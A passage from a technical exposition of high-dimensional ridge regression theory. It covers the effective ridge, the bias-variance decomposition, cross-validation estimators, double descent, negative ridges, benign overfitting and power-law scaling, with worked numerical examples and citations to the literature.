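Adding the two terms gives the central formula for ridge regression:

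E = [κ²·w*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w* + σ²γ]/(1 − γ).

With ηₖ for the eigenvalues of Σ and w*ₖ for the components of w* along its eigenvectors, this is

E = (1/(1 − γ)) · [κ² Σₖ ηₖ(w*ₖ)²/(ηₖ + κ)² + (σ²/n) Σₖ ηₖ²/(ηₖ + κ)²].

The bracket is the error ridge regression would have if Σ̂ equaled Σ, but with the effective ridge κ in place of λ. The only other correction for a finite sample is the division by 1 − γ. As n grows with d fixed, κ tends to λ and γ tends to zero, so both corrections disappear.

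To use the formula, we solve for κ, compute γ and evaluate the two sums. In the earlier example, with n = 100, ten strong directions of variance 10, a thousand weak directions of variance 0.1, and λ = 0.1, κ is 1.12 and γ is 0.148. If w* has length 1 and lies in the strong directions, predicting zero for every input gives an error of 10, and ridge regression reduces this to 0.12, plus 0.17σ² for the noise. If w* lies in the weak directions instead, predicting zero gives an error of 0.1, and ridge regression reduces this only to 0.099, plus the same noise term. The results differ only because of how w* aligns with the eigenvectors of Σ, since the spectrum, ridge and sample size are the same in both cases.

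### The signal term is not the bias

Atanasov and colleagues warn against calling the term with w* the bias and the term with σ² the variance. In statistics, the bias is the error of the average prediction, where the average is over all the randomness in the training set, in the inputs as well as the noise. The variance is the mean squared deviation of the individual predictions from that average.

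The average weights contain a single resolvent, so their equivalent is Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹w*. Their error gives

bias² = κ²·w*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w*.

This is exactly what the double substitution produced. The shortcut that fails for the test error gives the correct squared bias, because the bias compares averages over independent training sets. The variance is the rest of the error:

variance = γ/(1 − γ) · (bias² + σ²).

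The signal term, bias²/(1 − γ), therefore contains some variance, because training sets with different inputs give different fitted functions even when the labels have no noise. Without label noise, γ is the share of the test error that comes from the draw of the inputs. Label noise enters only through the term σ²γ/(1 − γ), which also comes from having a finite sample.

*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) call the whole signal term the bias. Both papers hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the label noise. Their totals agree with the formula above, but their bias is 1/(1 − γ) times the one defined here.

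At a fixed ridge, the effective ridge κ falls as n grows, and the squared bias falls with κ. More data therefore always reduces the squared bias. If the test error rises when we add samples, as in double descent, the rise comes from the variance, including the part of the variance in the signal term.

The split also predicts the effect of averaging models. If we fit ridge regression separately to m independent training sets of size n and average the predictions, the squared bias stays the same and the variance is divided by m. Averaging many models thus removes the factor 1/(1 − γ), but κ keeps its value for a sample of size n.

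### A worked example

For Σ = I the quadratic equation for κ has an explicit solution, which also fixes γ and E:

κ = ½(q + λ − 1 + √((q + λ − 1)² + 4λ)), γ = q/(1 + κ)², E = [κ²|w*|²/(1 + κ)² + σ²γ]/(1 − γ).

Take |w*| = 1, twice as many dimensions as samples (q = 2), and noise variance σ² = 0.5. Predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1. The table shows the error of ridge regression and its parts.

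| λ | κ | γ | Bias² | Variance from the inputs | Variance from label noise | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.184 | 0.419 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 2.414 | 0.172 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 5.702 | 0.045 | 0.724 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.781 |

At λ = 0 the fit interpolates the training labels, and its test error is no better than that of predicting zero, because its squared bias is only 0.25 but its variance is 0.75. Raising λ to 1 doubles the squared bias and cuts the variance to 0.21. Beyond λ = 1 the squared bias grows faster than the variance shrinks.

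Averaging would also help at λ = 0. The average of ten interpolating models, each with its own training set, has an error of 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325. Pooling the ten sets is better still, because it lowers q to 0.2, and least squares then has an error of σ²q/(1 − q) = 0.125.

### The best ridge

The minimum in the table lies at λ = 1 exactly, and finding it does not require the effective ridge. When Σ = I, the distribution of Gaussian inputs looks the same in every direction, so only the length of w* matters. The exact error is then an average, over the eigenvalues μ of Σ̂, of

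(λ²|w*|² + σ²qμ)/(μ + λ)².

Differentiating with respect to λ gives 2μ(λ|w*|² − σ²q)/(μ + λ)³. For every positive μ this changes sign at the same point, so the best ridge is

λ = σ²q/|w*|²,

whatever the eigenvalues turn out to be. In the example it is 0.5 · 2 = 1. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, gave this argument for a linear network in 1991, after averaging over random true weights, and remarked on how little the answer depends on. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proved it for Gaussian inputs with Σ = I and any fixed w*, at every finite n and d.

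At the best ridge, each term in the average simplifies to σ²q/(μ + λ). The error is then σ²q times the average eigenvalue of the resolvent, and in the limit the error is |w*|²κ/(1 + κ). In the example σ²q = 1, so the error, 0.707, equals the eigenvalue of the equivalent in the last section.

Dicker showed that, in the proportional limit, ridge regression with this λ has the smallest possible worst-case error over all true weights w* of a given length, among both linear and nonlinear estimators. When d/n grows without bound, even the best estimator does no better than predicting zero. If w* is known to be sparse, however, an estimator that exploits the sparsity can do much better.

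For a general Σ, the same ridge is optimal if w* points in a random direction. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, assume that the coordinates of w* are random with mean zero and variance α²/d, so α² is the expected squared length of w*. The best ridge is then λ = σ²q/α² for every Σ. If the weights are also Gaussian, ridge regression with this λ is the Bayes estimator, so no method has a lower average error.

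The error at this ridge has a short form. The sum κ² Σₖ ηₖ/(ηₖ + κ)² equals κ(df₁ − df₂). Inserting this and α²/d = σ²/(nλ) into the error formula cancels γ, and what remains is

E + σ² = σ²κ/λ.

The prediction error is thus the noise variance times the ratio of the effective ridge to the actual one. In the example, it is σ²κ/λ = 0.5 · 2.414 = 1.207, the sum of the excess error 0.707 and the noise variance 0.5.

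Dobriban and Wager also show how E + σ² at the best ridge behaves as the signal strength α grows while the noise stays fixed. For q < 1 it levels off at σ²/(1 − q), whatever Σ is. It grows in proportion to α at q = 1 and to α² for q > 1, where a fixed share of the signal cannot be recovered. For Σ = I that share is 1 − 1/q. This confirmed a conjecture by Liang and Srebro, who had argued for the same three regimes from the case Σ = I.

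The other consequence is a trade-off between predicting the labels and estimating the weights. At q = 1 and the best ridge,

(E + σ²) · 𝔼‖ŵ − w*‖² = σ²α²

for every Σ. No correlation structure makes both tasks easy. Strongly correlated inputs make prediction easy, because a few directions carry most of the variance, but the data then hardly determine the individual weights.

These results average over the direction of w*. When w* lies along the eigenvectors of Σ with large eigenvalues, a smaller ridge can give a lower test error, and Hastie and colleagues give a model in which the best ridge is zero once d is much larger than n.

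### Training error and cross-validation

The best ridge depends on σ² and the length of w*, which are usually unknown. Dicker showed that an estimate of the length can replace the true value without loss in the limit, provided the signal is not too weak. A more general approach is to use the theory to estimate the test error for each candidate ridge from the training error.

Let ŵ₋ᵢ be the ridge solution without sample i, with the sums still divided by n. The Sherman–Morrison identity from the last section relates the two residuals of that sample:

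yᵢ − xᵢᵀŵ = (yᵢ − xᵢᵀŵ₋ᵢ)/(1 + xᵢᵀG₋ᵢxᵢ/n).

On the right, the numerator is a genuine test residual, because ŵ₋ᵢ does not depend on sample i. Its mean square is close to E + σ². The denominator is close to the same number for every sample, 1 + δ = κ/λ. Squaring and averaging over the samples gives the training error:

E_train = (λ/κ)²(E + σ²).

Fitting a sample shrinks its residual by the factor λ/κ = 1 − df₁(κ)/n, which doesn't depend on the true weights or the noise. In the example at λ = 1, the test error on noisy labels is 1.207, so the training error is 1.207/2.414² = 0.207, about a sixth as large.

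A direct calculation gives the same training error. The vector of training residuals is λ(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹y, and the mean of their squares has a signal part, λ²w*ᵀΣ̂G²w*, and a noise part, (σ²λ²/n)Tr[(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻²]. Up to a factor, both parts are derivatives with respect to λ of expressions with a single resolvent. The signal part comes from Σ̂G, whose equivalent is Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, and the noise part comes from Tr[(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹]/n, whose equivalent is 1/κ. Differentiating these equivalents, with dκ/dλ = 1/(1 − γ), and adding the two parts gives (λ/κ)²(E + σ²).

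The training inputs alone determine λ/κ, because df₁(κ) is the equivalent of Tr[Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]. Hence

E + σ² ≈ E_train/(1 − Tr[Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]/n)².

Statisticians have used the right-hand side since the 1970s under the name generalised cross-validation. It requires only one fit per value of λ, with no held-out data and no knowledge of Σ or w*. In the example with n = 1,000 and d = 2,000, the trace is about 586, and dividing the training error of 0.207 by (1 − 586/1,000)² recovers 1.207. The estimate includes the noise σ², which is the same for every λ and so does not affect which λ gives the lowest estimate.

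For an interpolating fit this form breaks down, because both the training error and the denominator are zero. Writing both in terms of the n × n matrix K = XXᵀ/n cancels the common factor λ²:

E + σ² ≈ (yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y/n)/(Tr[(K + λI)⁻¹]/n)².

The right-hand side is the kernel alignment risk estimator. It stays finite at λ = 0 as long as K is invertible. It also works for kernel regression, where K contains the kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. The estimator's denominator is an estimate of 1/κ², so the same matrix also gives an estimate of the effective ridge κ.

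Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation divides each residual by its own factor instead of a common one. In high dimensions the factors are nearly equal, so the two methods agree. Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same test error, in the limit, as using the best λ.

The argument depends on a left-out sample behaving like new data. If every sample appears twice in the training set, removing one copy leaves the other behind, so the removed copy's residual is not a test residual and generalised cross-validation underestimates the test error. It also does not account for test inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs.

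### Who derived the formula, and under which assumptions

Several groups derived the formula independently, at first for special cases. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990), Krogh and Hertz studied a linear network that learns from a linear teacher, with uncorrelated inputs and noise-free labels. Using the Marchenko–Pastur law, they found that the final error, relative to predicting zero, is 1 − n/d for n < d and zero for n > d. When n < d, the samples span only n of the d directions, and the network learns nothing about the rest. They also found that noise in the training process makes the error diverge as n approaches d from above. They treated noisy labels in later work on weight decay, another name for the ridge, and in a companion paper from 1992.

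Dicker assumed Gaussian inputs with Σ = I and bounded the gap between the exact error and its closed-form limit at the best ridge. The gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) when d/n stays away from 1. If d/n may come arbitrarily close to 1, the guaranteed rate is only n^(−1/8).

Dobriban and Wager extended the result to general Σ, for inputs x = Σ^{1/2}z where the coordinates of z are independent and have bounded twelfth moments. Because w* is random, they could write the error using only traces. In their simulations, the limiting formula was already accurate with 16 dimensions for one covariance structure and 20 samples for another. However, averaging over w* removes the effect of alignment, which decides whether the fit learns 99% or 1% of the signal in the example with strong and weak directions.

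Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, kept the target fixed and calculated the error of kernel regression separately for each eigenvector, which they call a mode. For noise-free labels, mode k contributes

Eₖ = ηₖ(w*ₖ)² · κ²/((ηₖ + κ)²(1 − γ)).

Before training, mode k contributes ηₖ(w*ₖ)² to the test error. As n grows and κ falls, the error falls first in the modes with large eigenvalues. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, and kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, the modes are polynomials, and learning those of higher degree takes far more data. When D is large and the number of samples n is of order D^ℓ, the fit has learned the modes of degree below ℓ, is still learning those of degree ℓ, and has not learned the higher ones.

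Their derivation also differentiates with respect to an added term. They rescale the features to variance 1 and add a multiple of the identity, which is the same as adding JΣ in the original coordinates. They then calculate how the average resolvent changes when one more sample is added, treat n as a continuous variable, and solve the resulting differential equation. One step replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages, so the derivation is approximate. A separate replica calculation gives the same formula.

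Hastie and colleagues proved the formula for fixed w* and general Σ. Their theorems bound the difference between the true error and the formula at finite n and d, uniformly over the distributions that satisfy their assumptions. The bounds cover the interaction between w* and the eigenvectors of Σ, which averages out when w* is random.

Defilippis and colleagues prove bounds relative to the size of the error, which matters when the error itself tends to zero. If the error falls like 1/n, an absolute bound of 1/√n on the formula's inaccuracy is useless, but a relative bound of 1/√n is still informative. Under their assumptions, the relative gap for a random features model with p features is of order n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2), up to logarithms, and the input dimension does not appear in it. As p goes to infinity, their formula becomes the one for ridge regression derived above, with Σ the covariance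 of the kernel's features. The guarantee weakens as λ becomes small, because the bounds contain powers of 1/λ.

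## What happens when the ridge goes to zero?

Setting λ to zero sends the effective ridge κ to zero only when there are more samples than dimensions. The equation for κ shows why:

1 = λ/κ + df₁(κ)/n.

The degrees of freedom df₁ are at most d. If d < n, then λ/κ is at least 1 − q, so κ is at most λ/(1 − q) and vanishes together with λ. If d > n, a κ close to zero would push df₁ towards d, and the right-hand side would exceed 1. As λ → 0, κ therefore approaches the positive solution of

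df₁(κ) = n.

An interpolating fit thus uses all n degrees of freedom that the samples allow, and κ is the threshold at which they run out.

### The ridge implied by interpolation

Take again n = 100 samples, with ten strong directions of variance 10 and a thousand weak directions of variance 0.1. Without a ridge the equation is

1 = 1/(10 + κ) + 1/(0.1 + κ),

and its solution is κ = 1, compared with 1.12 at λ = 0.1. Nearly all of it comes from the weak directions, whose total variance divided by n is 1000 · 0.1/100 = 1.

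The weak directions act on the strong ones much like a ridge of 1. The interpolating weights Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y depend on the inverse of the n × n matrix K = XXᵀ/n, which is the sum of a part from the strong directions and a part from the weak ones. The weak part has diagonal entries close to 1, off-diagonal entries of about 0.03, and eigenvalues between about 0.47 and 1.73, so it is roughly the identity matrix. Ridge regression on the strong directions alone, with λ = 1, would add exactly the identity matrix to the strong part.

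Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, prove a version of this statement for finite n and any d, even infinite d. If the first k directions are the strong ones, their bounds on the test error contain

λ + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} ηᵢ

in the place of the effective ridge. The bounds fix the error only up to constant factors, whereas the deterministic equivalent also gives the constants.

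### Double descent

For Σ = I the condition df₁(κ) = n becomes d/(1 + κ) = n, so κ = q − 1 when q > 1 and κ = 0 when q < 1. The variance factor γ is the smaller of q and 1/q. Inserting both into the error formula gives

E = σ²q/(1 − q) for q < 1,

E = |w*|²(1 − 1/q) + σ²/(q − 1) for q > 1.

The table evaluates them for |w*| = 1 and σ² = 0.5, where predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1.

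| q = d/n | κ | γ | Signal term | Noise term | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 5.00 | 5.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

At q = 1 the formula diverges. For Gaussian inputs with d > n + 1, the exact noise term is σ²n/(d − n − 1), so at n = 100 and d = 110 the exact error is 5.65, while the formula gives 5.09. At n = 1,000 and d = 1,100 the exact error is 5.14.

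The peak appears where γ approaches 1, and a short identity shows when this happens. Write fₖ = ηₖ/(ηₖ + κ) for the fraction recovered along direction k. For an interpolating fit with d > n, these fractions add up to n, and therefore

1 − γ = (1/n) Σₖ fₖ(1 − fₖ).

A direction adds to this sum only if the fit learns it partially. When d is barely larger than n, the fit must learn nearly every direction almost completely to match the noisy labels. At q = 1.1, the learned fraction of each direction is 0.91, and 1 − γ is only 0.09. With many more dimensions than samples, each fraction is small, κ is large, and γ is far from 1. Atanasov and colleagues give the bound γ ≤ η₁/(η₁ + κ), where η₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This bound is below 1 whenever κ is positive, so the implied ridge keeps the error finite beyond the peak.

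The weights grow large at the peak. At q = 1.1 the expected squared length of ŵ is 5.91, although w* has length 1. Wang and colleagues plot the error against this squared length instead of against d. With Σ = I, the error rises along the straight line E = 𝔼|ŵ|² − |w*|² when d < n. When d > n, it follows a separate curve that falls until the squared length reaches |w*|² − σ² and then rises, and neither curve has a second descent.

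The second descent in this example is also modest. Its lowest error, 0.91, is much higher than the 0.50 at q = 0.5, because with Σ = I every added dimension contains as much of the signal as any other. A well-chosen ridge removes the peak. At q = 1.1 the best ridge is σ²q = 0.55, which reduces the error from 5.09 to 0.53.

### Further peaks

The error can also peak far from n = d, and it can do so without any label noise. Suppose that the inputs have 100 directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Let the target have variance 1 from the strong directions and 0.5 from the weak ones. There is no noise and no ridge. Solving df₁(κ) = n for several sample sizes gives:

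| n | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.42 | 1.46 | 2.81 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

At n = 100 the error is almost twice the 1.5 that comes from predicting zero, although d is 10,100. A hundred samples are too few to learn the weak directions, so the part of the target that depends on them acts like label noise of variance 0.5. The weak inputs also act as a ridge, but its size is only 1/100 = 0.01. The error from the strong directions is therefore 2.31, the same as in the isotropic problem with q = 1, σ² = 0.5 and λ = 0.01. The unlearned part of the target adds another 0.5, for a total of 2.81.

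Atanasov and colleagues treat the general case, in which the spectrum consists of several plateaus, each with much smaller eigenvalues and many more directions than the one before. When n is close to the number of directions in one plateau, the model has already learned the plateaus with larger eigenvalues, and those with smaller eigenvalues act as an extra ridge and extra noise. Each plateau can produce its own peak in the test error, and label noise adds a divergence at n = d. Kernels on a high-dimensional sphere have spectra of this kind, with one plateau for each polynomial degree.

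### A spiked covariance

The simplest departure from Σ = I is a single strong direction, Σ = I + s·vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector and s is the spike strength. One direction among d adds a negligible amount to df₁/n, so κ = q − 1 and γ = 1/q, as without the spike. But the spike changes the fraction of the target that the fit recovers along v from 1/(1 + κ) to (1 + s)/(1 + s + κ).

Let w* have length 1 and let A be the cosine of its angle with v. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, derive the noise-free error for q > 1:

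E = (1 − 1/q) · [1 − A² + A²(1 + s)/(1 + s/q)²].

They state it for a two-layer linear network trained from very small initial weights, which ends at the same minimum-norm solution.

When q = 2 and s = 10, a target along the spike gives E = 0.5 · 11/36 = 0.153, which is 1.4% of the target's variance of 1 + s = 11. A target orthogonal to the spike has variance 1 and gives E = 0.5, which is half its variance. For a target in between, the error is the weighted average of 0.153 and 0.5, with weights A² and 1 − A².

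Relative to the target variance, the error along the spike is (1 − 1/q)/(1 + s/q)², which always falls as s grows. The absolute error can rise at first, because a stronger spike also increases the target variance. For q > 2, the absolute error drops below its value at s = 0 only when s exceeds q(q − 2), which is 15 at q = 5.

### Why the best ridge can be negative

The ridge implied by interpolation may be larger than is best for the data, in which case a negative λ can cancel part of it. When d > n and λ < 0, the penalised loss has no minimum over all weights, because it falls without limit in directions perpendicular to the training inputs. But it has a unique minimum within the span of those inputs, as long as −λ is smaller than the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂.

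In the example with ten strong and a thousand weak directions, let w* have length 1 and lie in the strong directions. At λ = 0 the error is 0.099 + 0.20σ². At λ = −0.31, κ falls from 1 to 0.6 and the error becomes 0.045 + 0.41σ². The negative ridge roughly halves the signal term and doubles the noise term, so λ = −0.31 gives a lower error than λ = 0 when σ² is below 0.25. Differentiating the error formula at λ = 0 shows that some negative ridge is best whenever σ² is below 0.68. The target has variance 10, so this covers a wide range of realistic noise levels.

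*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) finds that when the data have the effect of an added ridge, the best explicit ridge is the usual optimum minus this implicit ridge. Suppose that n = 100 and that 100 directions of variance 1 contain the whole signal, with |w*| = 1. The usual optimum is then σ². If a very large number of weak, irrelevant directions adds an implicit ridge of 0.5, the best explicit ridge is about zero for σ² = 0.5 and about −0.4 for σ² = 0.1.

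Statisticians noted decades ago that the ridge could be negative, but the idea drew wide attention in 2020, when Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez found that the best ridge for real high-dimensional data can be zero or negative. They also proved that a negative ridge can help when the covariance has one spike. In the spiked example above, with the target along the spike and no noise, a ridge of −0.13 reduces the error from 0.153 to 0.128.

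Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, work out when this happens in the proportional limit. For d > n, the best ridge is negative if the signal is strong relative to the noise and the target has its large components along the eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues. If the alignment is reversed, the best ridge is positive. For d < n, the best ridge is never negative, because there is no implicit ridge for a negative λ to cancel. It is also never negative if Σ = I or if w* points in a random direction, which is why the optimal ridge σ²q/α² of Dobriban and Wager is always positive. Dobriban and Wager's results therefore do not conflict with those of Kobak and colleagues.

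The benefit of a negative λ depends on testing with new inputs. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, measure the error on the training inputs with fresh label noise, and find that the best ridge is then the noise variance times a positive quantity. A fit without a ridge has no bias on the training inputs, so a negative λ has no bias to correct there.

Tsigler and Bartlett show that the gain from a negative ridge can exceed a constant factor. They consider a covariance with a few equal spikes and a long flat tail. If the noise is small enough and the tail long enough, their upper bound on the error with a negative ridge is smaller than their lower bound on the error at λ = 0.

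### Benign overfitting

Fitting noisy labels exactly leads to very large test error at the peak, but on some data sets a model can fit every noisy label and still predict almost as well as the true weights. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) call this benign overfitting and determine which covariances allow it. They studied it because deep networks often predict well after fitting noisy labels perfectly.

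The error of an interpolating fit vanishes if both its noise term and its signal term do. The noise term is σ²γ/(1 − γ), so γ must tend to zero. For a fixed target, the signal term vanishes only if κ falls far below the variance of every direction in which the target has a component. With Σ = I, these two conditions conflict. As q grows, γ = 1/q tends to zero but κ = q − 1 tends to infinity, so the noise term vanishes but the fit learns none of the signal.

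A covariance with a few strong directions and a long weak tail can satisfy both. Let the first k directions have variances well above κ and the others well below it. The strong directions contribute about k to df₂. The implied ridge is roughly κ ≈ Σ_{i>k} ηᵢ/n, and each weak direction contributes about ηᵢ²/κ². Dividing by n gives

γ ≈ k/n + n/R, with R = (Σ_{i>k} ηᵢ)²/Σ_{i>k} ηᵢ².

R equals the number of weak directions when they all have the same variance, and is smaller otherwise. In the running example, k = 10 and R = 1,000, so the estimate of γ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while the exact value is 0.165.

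The expression k/n + n/R is also what Bartlett and colleagues obtain, without deterministic equivalents. They choose k as the smallest number for which

Σ_{i>k} ηᵢ ≥ b·n·η_{k+1},

where b is a constant. In other words, the ridge implied by the tail must be at least b times the largest variance in the tail. They prove that the part of the error due to label noise is σ²(k/n + n/R) up to constant factors. For a largest eigenvalue of 1, the covariance is benign if k/n, n/R and Tr(Σ)/n all tend to zero. The last condition controls the signal term, since an interpolating fit has κ ≤ Tr(Σ)/n. Their proof assumes that the inputs have independent coordinates in the eigenbasis of Σ, with tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.

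One of their examples is a rapidly decaying spectrum plus a small constant, ηₖ = exp(−k/τ) + ε for k ≤ d. Overfitting is benign in this example exactly when d/n tends to infinity and εd/n tends to zero slower than exponentially in n. For n = 1,000, d = 100,000, τ = 10 and ε = 0.001, the formulas give κ ≈ 0.10 and γ ≈ 0.024. Fitting all the noisy labels exactly adds only 2.5% of σ² to the error. For a target along the first eigenvector, the fit also misses about 1% of the target's variance. The label noise ends up in the weights on the 100,000 weak directions, which contribute very little to the prediction on a new input.

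These results concern the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, which gradient descent from zero finds. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) examines interpolators that minimise other norms. For the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute weights, whether benign overfitting occurs can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

### Power-law spectra

Many data sets have covariances whose eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank, ηₖ = k^(−α). For α > 1 the total variance is finite and d can be infinite. Replacing the sum in df₁ by an integral and substituting u = kκ^(1/α) gives

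df₁(κ) ≈ ∫ dk/(1 + κk^α) = C·κ^(−1/α), with C = ∫ du/(1 + u^α),

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. Without a ridge df₁ = n, so κ = (C/n)^α, which scales as n^(−α). For α = 2 the constant C is π/2, and κ is about 2.5/n².

The same substitution gives df₂. Integration by parts shows that ∫ du/(1 + u^α)² = (1 − 1/α)·C, and therefore γ = 1 − 1/α for every large n. The noise term of an interpolating fit is then

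σ²γ/(1 − γ) = σ²(α − 1).

The excess error from interpolating noisy labels does not fall as the sample grows, and for α = 2 it equals σ². This overfitting is neither catastrophic nor benign, and it becomes milder as α approaches 1. Bartlett and colleagues show that for ηₖ = k^(−α)·ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign exactly when α = 1 and β > 1. Even then, k/n and n/R shrink only like 1/ln n, so the excess error falls very slowly.

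If α < 1, d must be finite, and Atanasov and colleagues find that κ scales as d^(1−α)/n when d is much larger than n. The variance factor γ tends to zero as d/n grows. Benign overfitting then requires d to be much larger than n, but d^(1−α) to be much smaller than n. These conditions are far easier to meet than those in the infinite-dimensional case.

The signal term depends on how quickly the target's variance falls along the spectrum. The source exponent r describes this:

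ηₖ(w*ₖ)² ~ k^(−(1 + 2αr)).

The directions beyond rank K then contain a share of the target's variance that scales as K^(−2αr), so a large r means that the strong directions contain nearly all of the target. The noise-free error has two sources:

- The fit hardly learns the directions beyond rank n, and they contribute n^(−2αr).
- Along each direction k well below n, the fit leaves an error of κ²(w*ₖ)²/ηₖ, which scales as n^(−2α)·k^(2α − 1 − 2αr). Summed up to n, this gives n^(−2αr) if r < 1, where the last terms dominate, and n^(−2α) if r > 1, where the first terms dominate.

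Together they give E ~ n^(−2α·min(r, 1)). Once r exceeds 1, a smoother target no longer makes the error fall faster with n, because the implied ridge shrinks even the strongest direction by a relative amount of order κ. For α = 2 and r = 0.5, the error scales as n^(−2), so doubling the sample divides it by four. If all components w*ₖ have the same size, then r = (α − 1)/(2α) and the error falls only as n^(−(α−1)), or 1/n for α = 2.

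With a fixed explicit ridge λ, this decline stops once n exceeds about λ^(−1/α). Beyond that point, κ stays near λ and the noise-free error levels off at about λ^(2m), where m = min(r, 1). The error keeps falling only if the ridge shrinks as the sample grows. When λ ~ n^(−c), label noise and the ridge produce four regimes, which Cui and colleagues identified in 2021 and Atanasov and colleagues rederive from κ and γ.

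| Regime | Ridge | Further condition | Error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal dominated | c > α | σ² much smaller than n^(−2αm) | n^(−2αm) |
| Noise dominated | c > α | σ² much larger than n^(−2αm) | σ², constant in n |
| Ridge dominated | c < α | c < α/(1 + 2αm), fixed σ² | n^(−2cm) |
| Noise mitigated | c < α | c > α/(1 + 2αm), fixed σ² | σ²·n^(−(α−c)/α) |

For c > α, the explicit ridge is negligible next to the implied ridge, and the fit behaves as if λ were zero. With a small fixed σ², the fit's learning curve first falls steeply and then flattens at σ²(α − 1). For α = 2, r = 0.5 and σ² = 0.0001, this change occurs at roughly n = 100.

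For c < α the ridge exceeds the implied one, and γ scales as λ^(−1/α)/n, which tends to zero. The noise term falls with n, but the signal term falls more slowly than it would without a ridge. The two terms fall at the same rate when c = α/(1 + 2αm), and the error then scales as n^(−2αm/(1 + 2αm)). For α = 2 and r = 0.5, the best ridge and the error both shrink as n^(−2/3), whereas the error falls as n^(−2) for noise-free labels.

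## Do the formulas hold for real data?

Most of the proofs so far assume inputs of the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, where the coordinates of z are independent. Images and kernel features do not have this form, yet the formulas predict the error of kernel regression on images well. The leave-one-out derivation shows why, and for which data sets the formulas will fail.

### Kernel regression in the eigenbasis

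Let the raw input x have D coordinates, for example pixels, and let d count the features of the kernel, which may be infinitely many. A kernel has eigenfunctions φₖ and eigenvalues ηₖ: averaging k(x, x′)φₖ(x′) over random inputs x′ gives ηₖφₖ(x). The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, each has mean square 1, and together they reproduce the kernel:

k(x, x′) = Σₖ ηₖφₖ(x)φₖ(x′).

The k-th feature is therefore √ηₖ·φₖ(x), and the covariance Σ of the features is diagonal with entries ηₖ. A target f* = Σₖ vₖφₖ is linear in these features, with weights w*ₖ = vₖ/√ηₖ. Substituting this into the error formula gives

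E = [κ² Σₖ vₖ²/(ηₖ + κ)² + σ²γ]/(1 − γ),

with the same equation for κ as before. The number vₖ² is the part of the target's mean square that lies along φₖ. The sum converges for every target with a finite mean square, even if w* has infinite length.

These features are far from Gaussian. If x is a single standard Gaussian number and the kernel is wide, the first three eigenfunctions after the constant one are close to x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6. They are uncorrelated, but the first determines all the others. The second has a fourth moment of 15, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable.

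### Gaussian universality

Despite such dependence, Gaussian universality often holds, meaning that the test error is the same as for Gaussian features with the same covariance. The leave-one-out derivation explains why. Apart from the covariance Σ, it uses the distribution of a sample x only to show that xᵀGx/n stays close to Tr(ΣG)/n, where G is the resolvent without that sample. The individual coordinates can have any distribution, as long as their fluctuations cancel in the sum.

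How well they cancel depends more on the dimension D of the raw inputs than on the number of features. For example, D = 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates give 5,050 uncorrelated polynomial features of degree two. The sum of their squares is (S² − 2S + D)/2 with S = ‖x‖², so it depends only on the squared length of the input. Its relative standard deviation is 0.28, compared with 0.02 for 5,050 independent Gaussian features. The first shrinks like 1/√D, so the quadratic form concentrates only when the inputs are high-dimensional.

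### What is proved

The theorems of Hastie and colleagues cover n and d of comparable size and bound the absolute error of the formula. The ratio d/n has no meaning for a kernel with infinitely many features, and even for finite d it can be unclear which limit applies. *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) gives the example of n = 1,000 and d = 50, where one could treat d as fixed or as proportional to n. The paper proves that the same formula holds for any d, including infinite d, so this choice is unnecessary. For least squares in the example, the formula gives 0.0526σ², compared with the exact value of 0.0527σ² for Gaussian inputs and the textbook estimate of 0.05σ².

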